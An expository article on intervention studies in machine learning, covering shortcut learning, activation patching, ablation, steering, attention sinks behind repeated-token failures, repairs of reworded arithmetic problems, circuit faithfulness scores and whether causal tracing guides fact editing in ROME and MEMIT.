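# Intervention studies on AI model failures: does fixing a diagnosed mechanism improve robustness?

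## What an intervention study tests

An intervention study is an experiment that tests an explanation for a known kind of mistake in an AI model. Researchers change the supposed cause and check whether the mistake goes away and stays away. The model is nearly always a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. When the network processes an input, it computes further numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Researchers can read and change both weights and activations, so they can act on the supposed cause directly. But a fix can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong, as a small invented example shows.

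### The cow classifier

Suppose a company trains an image classifier to label photographs "cow" or "no cow". Almost every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and most of the photographs without cows show places without grass. The classifier adds two numbers. The shape of the animal contributes +1 if there is a cow and −1 if there is none. The background contributes +2 for grass and −2 for anything else. If the sum is above zero, the label is "cow". A cow on grass scores +3 and an empty beach scores −3, so both are labeled correctly. But a cow on a beach scores −1 and is labeled "no cow", while an empty meadow scores +1 and is labeled "cow".

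Real classifiers behave similarly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach, and networks that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper uses the term "shortcut" for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. Reliance on the background is the best documented shortcut in natural images, according to *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026). Ordinary testing does not expose it because developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets. The test cows therefore stand on grass too, and a rule about grass scores as well as a rule about cows.

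The company therefore collects a new test set containing only pictures of cows on beaches. The classifier gets every picture wrong, and three teams try to fix it.

The background team pastes the cows onto random backgrounds, adds the same backgrounds without cows, and retrains. Grass no longer predicts anything, so the contribution of the background falls to 0. The cut-off team sets the software to answer "cow" for any sum above −2, without changing the network. The blur team blurs the backgrounds in the training pictures, but also switches to sharper originals, and then retrains. The blur reduces the background's contribution only from 2 to 1.9, while the sharper pictures raise the contribution of shape from 1 to 3.

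All three teams now score 100% on the beach test. Other pictures separate them. (A half-hidden cow provides half the usual evidence of shape.)

| Picture | Original | Background team | Cut-off team | Blur team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +3, cow | +1, cow | +3, cow | +4.9, cow |
| Cow on a beach | −1, no cow (wrong) | +1, cow | −1, cow | +1.1, cow |
| Empty meadow | +1, cow (wrong) | −1, no cow | +1, cow (wrong) | −1.1, no cow |
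| Half-hidden cow on a beach | −1.5, no cow (wrong) | +0.5, cow | −1.5, cow | −0.4, no cow (wrong) |

### The basic terms

A failure mode is a repeatable kind of error, defined by the inputs that provoke it and the wrong behaviour that results. Here the inputs are pictures in which the animal and background don't match, and the wrong behaviour is an answer based on the background rather than the animal.

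The mechanism is the internal computation that produces the failure mode. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the causality literature, where a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. In the cow classifier, the chain runs from green texture, through the background number, to the sum and the answer. Sometimes a model fails because it lacks a computation. A network that had never learned to detect animal shapes would also fail on beaches, and deleting its response to grass would not help.

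A diagnosis is a testable claim that a particular mechanism causes a particular failure mode. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity, or only on something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. Either diagnosis could explain the refusal, but only the second predicts that the model would also refuse a harmless question about that group.

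An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's weights, activations, training, architecture or input.

Robustness is how well correct behaviour survives changes in the input, the setting or later training. The word means little until someone specifies the changes. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, ask for four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that varies, a domain of permitted variations, and a tolerance. If T is the target, T(m) is its value after the modifier is set to m, d is a measure of distance, and α is the tolerance, then the target is robust when d(T, T(m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain. For the cow classifier, T could be the share of correct answers and m the background, with a domain of grass, sand and snow and a tolerance of two percentage points. A classifier that is robust on this domain may not be robust if the domain also includes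 car parks.

### Three claims

To show that a fix repaired a mechanism, a study has to establish three separate claims:

- The mechanism claim: the intervention changed the mechanism that the diagnosis names.
- The behaviour claim: the failure became rarer.
- The attribution claim: the failure became rarer because the mechanism changed.

To test the mechanism claim, the company can swap grass for sand behind the same animal and measure how far the sum moves. It moves by 4 points in the original classifier, by 0 after the background team's work, by 4 after the cut-off team's and by 3.8 after the blur team's. Only the background team can make all three claims. The cut-off team can make only the behaviour claim. The blur team can make the behaviour claim and, barely, the mechanism claim, but its explanation of why the score rose is false. Sharper pictures without blur would give a cow on a beach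 3 − 2 = +1, a correct answer, while blur without sharper pictures would give 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, which is still wrong.

The blur team lacked what philosophers of causation call a "surgical" intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes this as a change in a supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. Its counterexample is a drug trial in which the drug does nothing and patients recover because of a placebo effect. In the blur team's study, the sharper pictures correspond to the placebo effect.

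Researchers who study human behaviour have faced the same problem with programmes for exercise or medication. In *Measuring processes of change in behavioural interventions*, Schenk, Michie and colleagues (2025) set out four steps: identify a mechanism, measure it, test whether the intervention changes it, and test whether that change is associated with a change in behaviour. They report that few randomised trials measure the supposed mechanism and fewer still take the last step. Even an association may be too weak a standard, since the blur team's mechanism and its score did change together. A working group of the US National Institutes of Health set a stricter test: whether the intervention changes behaviour "via its effect on the target" (quoted in *Specification of Change Mechanisms in Pregnant Smokers for Malleable Target Identification*).

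A control intervention can test attribution. It matches the real intervention in size and form but has a random or irrelevant target. The blur team could have retrained on the same sharp pictures with an equal amount of blur somewhere harmless. An equal gain would have shown that the blurred backgrounds were irrelevant. Real interventions often work by several routes at once, and a statistical method called mediation analysis provides a formula for dividing a gain among them.

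The mechanism claim can also hold without the behaviour claim. If researchers completely remove the supposed cause and the failure continues unchanged, they have good evidence against the diagnosis, or at least evidence that some other mechanism can produce the same failure. If they change the cause only slightly, as with the blur on its own, a continuing failure is much weaker evidence.

### Symptom reduction and mechanism repair

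Symptom reduction means that the failure becomes rarer on the tested inputs, whether or not its cause has changed, so it requires only the behaviour claim. Mechanism repair requires all three claims: the failure becomes rarer, its cause changes, and the improvement comes from that change.

Medicine also distinguishes between correcting a fault and compensating for it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to gene networks, where changing a gene downstream of a fault may compensate for the fault without removing it. The blur team compensated in this sense. Their model's stronger shape signal outweighs the background signal when the whole cow is visible, but not when a rock hides half of it.

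*Mind the Gaps* (2026) defines the repair of language models less strictly, as a targeted modification that corrects a specified failure and preserves unrelated behaviour. This definition adds a requirement missing from the three claims, that the fix do no damage elsewhere, but it does not require the improvement to come from a change in the cause.

Reducing the symptom is often enough in practice. If the company's only camera points at one beach, the lower cut-off solves its problem without a drawback, because performance on meadows doesn't matter there. This depends on how far the inputs in use may stray from the tested ones and how much harm an error does. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, frame this as two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argue that the answers depend on the use. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may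 accept false alarms, while a video filter for children should exclude some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through.

The case for mechanism repair is stronger when the inputs are varied or unknown, when someone is looking for inputs that break the system, or when developers will train the model further. It is strongest when a team needs to know whether the diagnosis was true because it wants to use the same explanation on its next model. One useful check is a held-out trigger, an input that should cause the same failure by the same mechanism but that nobody used to design or tune the fix. The empty meadow is one example, and the cut-off team's fix fails on it.

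The repair can also cause new errors. Grass is real evidence of cows, so the background team's classifier, which no longer uses it, recognises an ordinary cow in a field with a margin of only +1, compared with +3 for the original. It may now misclassify a poor photograph that the original would have got right.

### Inside a transformer

Many of the models in this field are language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in small pieces. This account follows *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that produce a behaviour.

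The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model turns every token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far at that position in the text. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP, and each of these adds its output to what is already there:

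new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Because the hidden state is a sum of contributions, researchers can subtract or replace one and leave the others in place, although this will change what later layers compute. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with others, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A layer has many heads working side by side. In causal attention, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so a word near the end of a text cannot change the hidden states of the words before it. ("Causal" refers here to the order of the text and has nothing to do with the causes of a failure.)

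The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), or feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a kind of dictionary in which each unit responds to a certain pattern in the hidden state by adding certain content.

Five techniques are common in intervention studies. One is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning may update all the weights or only those the researchers select.

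A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues note that many claims based on probes were never tested causally.

Ablation switches off a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to test whether a behaviour depends on it.

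Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. A researcher might record a hidden state while the model completes "The capital of France is" and insert it at the same place while the model completes "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the state carried information that helps determine the answer. For both ablation and patching, the effect is F(with the changed state) − F(with the original state), where F is an output of interest, such as the score of the word "Paris".

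Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs, changing a state z to z + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers often compute v by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the same patch or ablation can be a test to find the cause of a behaviour or a treatment to change it. They also concede that the field has no standard way to check whether a method has located the right component. The blur team's result shows that a successful treatment can't simply replace that check.

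### Forms of intervention

Jeong (2026) complains in *Model Medicine* that developers treat models with prompts, fine-tuning, edits and new architectures but rarely connect the treatment to a systematic diagnosis. These treatments differ in what they can change.

Changes to a model's weights affect every later input. A weight edit computes new values for a small set of weights, such as those that seem to store one fact, while fine-tuning finds new values through further training. Jeong compares full fine-tuning to chemotherapy because it acts on the whole system. Both methods can damage behaviour unrelated to the failure.

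Ablation, patching and steering temporarily change a model's activations but leave its weights as they were, so the old behaviour normally returns when the intervention stops. This makes them convenient for experiments, since a researcher can vary the strength of the intervention and measure how the failure rate changes.

Changing the training objective or the training data changes which rules help the model do well in training. The background team did this by making grass useless as a clue and letting the model learn another rule. Researchers who use this approach don't choose the new computation, so they have to measure it afterwards.

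The architecture determines which computations are possible or easy. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that tells stars from moons by their location in the picture. A convolutional network could not use that shortcut because it applies the same detectors everywhere in an image. Changing the architecture can also give a model a computation it lacks. The changed model usually needs new training, and the fair comparison is then with the original architecture given the same training.

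Changes to the input include rewording a prompt, adding information to it, and cropping a photograph to the animal before the classifier receives it. These changes affect the activations indirectly and leave the weights unchanged. The faulty computation is still in the model, though the new input may not trigger it. Changing the software around a model can also leave the fault in place. The cut-off team changed the rule that turns a sum into an answer, but its network still adds two points for grass.

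## Diagnosing a mechanism and predicting what a repair should change

A diagnosis often starts from two similar inputs, one that the model handles correctly and one on which it fails. Researchers use activation patching and ablation to find where in the model the two runs begin to differ in a way that changes the answer.

### Activation patching

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, as with the prompts about France and Italy. Researchers usually do this for every activation of interest, one at a time, and measure how much each copy changes the scores of the two answers.

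The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about a location, so patching finds components that deal with the particular landmark but misses those that deal with English or with locations in general.

In a study of failures, researchers usually call the successful run "clean" and the failing run "corrupted". *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a model for tables of data, uses a restoration score to express the result of copying a clean state into the corrupted run:

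restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the output of interest in that run. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 points in the clean run, trails it by 2 in the corrupted run, and leads it by 1 after patching. The restoration is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output.

Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If the right answer depends on both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't recover it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the answer, but corrupting A has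 no effect because B is still intact.

Even a perfect restoration doesn't show where the fault began. A state copied from a late layer can restore the answer even if the fault began in an earlier layer, because the copied state contains the results of all the earlier correct computation. The output measure can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model may bring the scores of all the answers closer together, which looks like progress because the wrong answer started with a higher score. The result applies only to the kind of prompts that the researchers tested.

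### Ablation

Ablation needs no second input. In a transformer layer, zeroing the attention output removes one term from the sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + 0 + MLP output

If the failure disappears, the attention block was contributing to it on that input.

Replacing a component's output with zeros or an average removes everything the component was contributing, including information unrelated to the failure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports another objection, that zeros and averages take a model too far from any activations it could really have. A change in the output may then reflect an unnatural state rather than the loss of one function. Ablation can also understate a component's contribution, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components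 replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation revealed only the remaining 30%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states.

### From a location to a prediction

A diagnosis is more useful when it names a computation, because researchers can then work out its consequences before they attempt a fix. Knowing only that a failure depends on layer 12 gives them almost no idea which other inputs will fail. From the diagnosis that grass adds two points to the cow classifier's score, they can predict that the classifier will make errors on empty meadows, and that after a repair it will stop responding to grass and recognize ordinary cows by a smaller margin. A test could contradict any of these predictions, whereas a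 higher score on the beach pictures would fit almost any diagnosis.

### Why models fail to repeat a word

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers a diagnosis of this more specific kind. It concerns a surprising failure at a simple task. When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, some models start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues first described the problem in 2023 and found that ChatGPT could reproduce passages of its training data in this state.

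The explanation involves attention sinks. An attention head's weights across positions always add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. In many transformers, most of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. This token, called the attention sink, adds little to the result, but models can't produce fluent text without it.

For this to work, the model has to identify the first token. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, most attention heads in the first layer give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. But causal attention lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output therefore contains only its own content, while later tokens receive a mixture, and this difference marks the first token. Yona and colleagues found that a single neuron (one unit of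 an MLP) could perfectly separate marked from unmarked tokens.

In an early MLP, one or two other neurons, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large values to the hidden state. Later layers then attend heavily to the enlarged hidden state.

Repetition produces the same mark in the wrong place. Suppose that k other tokens come before n copies of a word. Let v be the content that a head copies from the word, v₁ to v_k the content it copies from the earlier tokens, and a₁ to a_k the weights it gives them. At the last copy, the attention output is:

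a₁v₁ + … + a_kv_k + (1 − a₁ − … − a_k)v

A word standing alone would produce exactly v. The difference between the two is a₁(v₁ − v) + … + a_k(v_k − v), which depends entirely on the weights of the earlier tokens. As the text grows, each of those weights shrinks, to at most e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. If no content vector is longer than r, it follows that:

size of the difference ≤ 2rk·e^δ / n

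Doubling the number of repetitions halves this bound. After enough repetitions, the last copy has almost the same attention output as a word at the start of a text. The first layer marks that copy, the sink neurons respond, and attention sinks form in the middle of the input. Yona and colleagues extend the proof from one layer to any number of layers.

Their measurements on LLaMA-2 fit this account. The hidden states of repeated words grew with the number of repetitions until they were about as large as that of the first token, and they attracted similar amounts of attention. To get causal evidence, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the neurons that contributed most at the first token. This reduced the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated words. They found such neurons in four models, though the number of repetitions needed varied about ninefold.

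### Failures without exact repetition

If this diagnosis is right, repetition matters only because it causes the first layer to mark the wrong token. Any other input that produces the mark should activate the same neurons. A rival explanation, such as too few long repetitions in the training data, gives no reason to expect this.

Yona and colleagues examined the first layer of LLaMA-2 and predicted which inputs without exact repetition would also produce hidden states far larger than those of ordinary tokens. The prediction held in their examples. A filter that blocks long repetitions would let these inputs through, so it would reduce the symptom without changing the mechanism.

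This confirms the prediction about the model's internal state. The evidence about its output is weaker, because the researchers did not measure how often such inputs cause the model to reveal training data. They say it is too hard to tell whether a given text comes from that data.

### The fix and its effects

The fix is to record a sink neuron's activation at the second token, treat this as the normal value, and write it into the same neuron at every later position, including those that the model generates. Later tokens then cannot acquire a sink through that neuron, but the first token keeps its useful sink, which deleting the sink neurons' output everywhere would destroy. The method relies on the second token being an ordinary one.

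For exact repetition, Yona and colleagues present a few outputs from LLaMA-1 before and after the fix as evidence that it prevents the drift into unrelated text. They do not report a failure rate. They say that the fix also works on the inputs without exact repetition, again with no rates before and after. The only systematic figures concern side effects, which they measured on five standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

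| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B, before → after | LLaMA-2-7B, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
| AI2-ARC | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

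Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That seems fair for the two LLaMA models, whose scores moved in both directions. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by 0.7 points on average, which looks more like a small but real decline.

The evidence for the mechanism claim is good, since the fix directly sets the activation of the suspected neuron. The behaviour claim rests on examples. A useful control for the attribution claim would have been to set the value of an unrelated neuron in the same way and see whether the model still drifted. The fix also acts late in the causal chain, so the first layer still marks repeated words and only the response to the mark changes. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the fix does not remove transformers' general difficulty with repeated tokens. They also report that some words never created sinks in LLaMA-2, and that the first layer of the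 other models behaved differently.

### Does the diagnosis apply to other models?

Later work supports the central idea. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) made the sixteenth token of ordinary texts attend only to itself, as the first token must. They counted a position as a sink for a head if the head gave it more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-2, the share of heads for which the sixteenth token was a sink rose from under 1% to 84%. It rose to 74% in Llama-3.2, 51% in Qwen2 and 47% in Pythia, but only from 4% to 15% in a later version of Mistral.

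Kiya and colleagues also gave the models texts made of one repeated token. Very large activations appeared at every position in Llama-3.2, even though each token spread its attention over many others. The formula for repeated words predicts this, because a mixture of identical contents is the same as any one of them. The effect was weaker in Mistral and Pythia, where it varied with the tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where every position in a repeated text had the statistical profile of a sink.

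GPT-2, an older model, produces its sink through a different mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, trace it to an interaction between the model's encoding of the first position and a constant term in its attention heads. Zeroing the three weight-matrix columns that the diagnosis singled out cut attention to the first token to 65.2% of its normal level, while zeroing three random columns left it at 100%. A control of this kind would have strengthened the repetition study. Other architectures lack one or more parts of this circuit and still have sinks, so a fix designed for GPT-2 may have no target in them.

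Large hidden states can also occur without attention sinks, and vice versa. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the two occur together largely because of where modern transformers normalise their hidden states, and that a different arrangement of normalisation separates them. A drop in the size of a hidden state is therefore only indirect evidence that a sink has gone.

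### Reworded arithmetic problems

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) diagnosed failures in three models and then tried to repair them. They reworded 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, without changing the answers. In 341 they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they wrote the numbers in another format. They counted a failure when a model solved the original but not the reworded version. This happened on 45.1% of the pairs for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the number format caused about twice as many failures as changing the names.

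For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues patched hidden states from the original run into the reworded one, layer by layer, at the tokens where the two differed. They called a model's failures "localized" if patching recovered more than half of them. If patching recovered under 10%, they compared ablations, calling the failures "distributed" if zeroing attention blocks recovered more answers than zeroing MLPs, and "entangled" if zeroing MLPs recovered more.

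They then tried to repair a larger set of failures. One method fine-tuned a few layers chosen based on the diagnosis. Another used steering, with a vector equal to the average difference between the hidden states for original and reworded problems.

| Model | Failure type | Recovered by patching | Recovered by the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Localized | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
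| Mistral-7B | Distributed | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entangled | 0 of 60 (0%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Steering gave the best result in each model, although fine-tuning tied with it on Qwen. An edit to Qwen's MLP weights scored −2 out of 180 and mostly produced malformed output.

The large gap for Llama-3 is understandable, because patching gives the model information that a repair doesn't have. For each problem, the researchers copied states from a run in which the model had read the original wording and was on course to answer correctly. That run doesn't exist in normal use, and anyone who had the original wording could give it to the model. A repair has to produce suitable states for every problem from the reworded version alone.

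Steering can fail even where patching works. If h is the hidden state for the original version of problem i and h′ is the state for the reworded version, patching adds the difference for that problem, dᵢ = h − h′. Steering adds the same vector to every problem, a multiple of the average of all the dᵢ. If one problem needs a shift of +3 in some direction and another needs −3, the average is 0 and steering helps neither. The 43 recoveries show that correct states at the changed words are often enough to recover the correct answer, but not whether any fixed change to the model could supply those states, or whether the layer where patching works best is also the best place for an edit.

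### Does the failure type predict whether a repair will work?

Han and colleagues conclude that it does, because the model with localized failures was the easiest to repair. But the study includes only one model of each type. Llama-3 differs from Mistral and Qwen in training data, architecture and much else, and any of these differences could explain the result.

Llama-3's advantage over Qwen is also small, at 5.0 percentage points (27 of 222 against 14 of 195), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +10.6. Its advantage over Mistral is clearer, at 6.9 points with an interval from about 1.9 to 11.9. The distinction between distributed and entangled failures also depends on small differences in counts. Zeroing attention blocks recovered 27 of Mistral's 60 failures, and zeroing MLPs recovered 21. For Qwen the counts were 24 and 29.

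A more serious gap is that the repair test had no random control. It used only problems that the model had just got wrong, so even an arbitrary disturbance would probably correct some answers. Steering with random vectors of the same strength would show how many. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, ran such a control on models that choose whether to use a software tool, and none of their 59 random directions matched the chosen one.

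The ablation results in Han and colleagues give a rough estimate of how a random control might have performed. On average, zeroing the attention output recovered a failure in 5.78 of Llama-3's 32 layers, 1.13 of Mistral's 32 and 1.75 of Qwen's 28. Zeroing it in one randomly chosen layer would therefore have recovered about 18%, 4% and 6% of the failures. The models rank in the same order under this crude intervention as under the targeted repairs, and on Llama-3 the crude intervention does better. The comparison is inexact because the ablations covered only 60 failures per model and the diagnostic tests focused on the position of the answer. Still, it suggests the simpler explanation that Llama-3's wrong answers may be easier to overturn with any intervention.

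The near-zero patching results for the other two models also need an explanation. In the earliest layers, replacing the states of all the changed words is close to giving the model the original problem, which it had solved, so every model should show many recoveries. Qwen had none. This may be because rewording can change the number of tokens, which makes it hard to match positions in the two runs. If so, part of the contrast between localized and other failures comes from the method.

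### How reliable is the diagnosis itself?

Many diagnoses name a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. To score a candidate circuit, researchers leave it in place and replace the signals on all connections outside it. The closer the output stays to that of the intact model, the higher the circuit's "faithfulness" score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*.

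They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model. Their main faithfulness score, F, was the negative of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the intact model's. They also measured Q, how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts. On most tasks this meant the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. If circuit B behaves better than circuit W, the score misranks them when:

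Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Four automated methods supplied the candidate circuits on four language tasks. When Geng and colleagues replaced the outside signals with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these errors were small, with the Q of the higher-ranked circuit lower by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. When they used zeros instead, the error rate across the four methods rose from 18.0% to 41.2%.

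Some errors were much larger in a separate experiment, where the researchers made candidate circuits by swapping parts of known circuits for other components. One task was to complete a range of years so that the end came after the start. When the score used activations from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% of pairs on this task. When it used zeros, it misranked 53.4%, about chance level, and the circuit it ranked higher was worse by 25.5 points on average.

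Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still take input from outside it, so replacing the outside signals changes what they compute. A circuit that tolerates the replacements may therefore outscore one that better reproduces the model's normal behaviour. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair to find a restoration that worked, but counted it only if it also worked on new prompts.

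The four language tasks used small models, GPT-2 small and one with four layers, and half of the 100 selected pairs came from smaller, partly artificial models with known circuits. Q also measures only behaviour, and two circuits can produce the same behaviour through different computations. A team that trusts the score when planning a repair may edit components that the intact model hardly uses for the task. New failure-provoking inputs, like those Yona and colleagues derived, avoid this weakness because researchers can test them on the intact model with nothing replaced.

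## Intervening at the diagnosed location: weight edits and activation steering

Experiments have tested two inferences about where to intervene in a model, and both have failed in prominent cases. The first is that when researchers trace a behaviour to a layer or a group of attention heads, they should repair it there. The second, which many studies make, is that if editing a suspected location changes the behaviour as intended, this is evidence that the location was right.

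### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT rewrite single facts in a language model. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues, who developed both, chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. They edited early layers because those had the largest effects on average.

Average tracing results can hide large differences between facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. If location matters, a fact traced to layer 6 should be easier to rewrite by editing layer 6 than a fact traced to layer 18.

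To trace the fact in "Paris is located in", researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Paris", so that the model no longer answers "France". They then copy states from the normal run into the noisy one. The tracing effect is the restoration score introduced earlier, calculated from the probability of the true answer. For example, it is 0.5 if a copied state restores half of the probability lost to the noise. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and used the largest effect at any token as the layer's score.

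They measured the success of an edit in a similar way. If q is the probability of the new, false answer that the edit is meant to produce, then:

rewrite score = (q after − q before) / (1 − q before)

A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model became certain of the new answer.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly, and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

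ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. The 94.7% may therefore reflect little more than the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which leaves tracing almost nothing to explain. On a more demanding test, whether the edit also works when the prompt is paraphrased, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing explains more here than on the original prompts, but still too little to help choose a layer.

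Facts stored in many layers at once could also have hidden a link, so Hase and colleagues checked the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. They got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT2-XL, and when they located facts by zeroing states instead of restoring them. All of these tests used short factual statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

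### Fact forcing

Tracing was also a poor guide to the three other kinds of edit that Hase and colleagues tried: erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and training the model to give the answer it gave under noise. With four editing methods, tracing never added more than 1.5 points to the explained variance in rewrite scores.

A somewhat stronger link appeared in a task called fact forcing, where the edit has to make the model give the true answer even though noise has been added to the subject. This task has the same input and goal as causal tracing.

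| Editing method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |
| ROME | 42.2% | 42.5% |
| MEMIT | 34.5% | 35.4% |

Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input. The other tasks rule out two alternative explanations, because results were similar whether the target answer was true or false, and whether the edit raised or lowered its probability. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the link nearly disappears with ROME and MEMIT. Fact forcing also has little practical use, since few people need a model to recognise a scrambled name.

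### Why an edit can work in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A transformer's hidden state is a running sum, so a large contribution from one layer can outweigh those from others. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 6 points to the score of "France". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Sweden" will change the answer, even though the later layers still add their 6 points to "France". An edit can therefore succeed at one layer even when tracing has correctly found that the fact is stored in others.

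They acknowledge a difficulty with this idea. Later layers need suitable input from earlier ones, and swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it. It is therefore surprising that the same edit works at so many layers, and the experiments don't explain why.

If the hypothesis is right, a high rewrite score could mean either that the model has lost the old fact or that a new fact outweighs it, and the second would be symptom reduction. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which helped to show that MLP states at the last token of the subject matter for factual recall. ROME also works better at that token than at others. They claim that tracing finds where a model carries information, which is not necessarily where an edit will work best.

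### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows the location was correct. They applied inference-time intervention, a steering method that Li, Patel and colleagues developed to make language models more truthful, to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

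The method trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Each selected head's steering vector is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, scaled by how much the activations vary in that direction. Wang and Veitch scored the answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could do well on truthfulness alone by avoiding the question.

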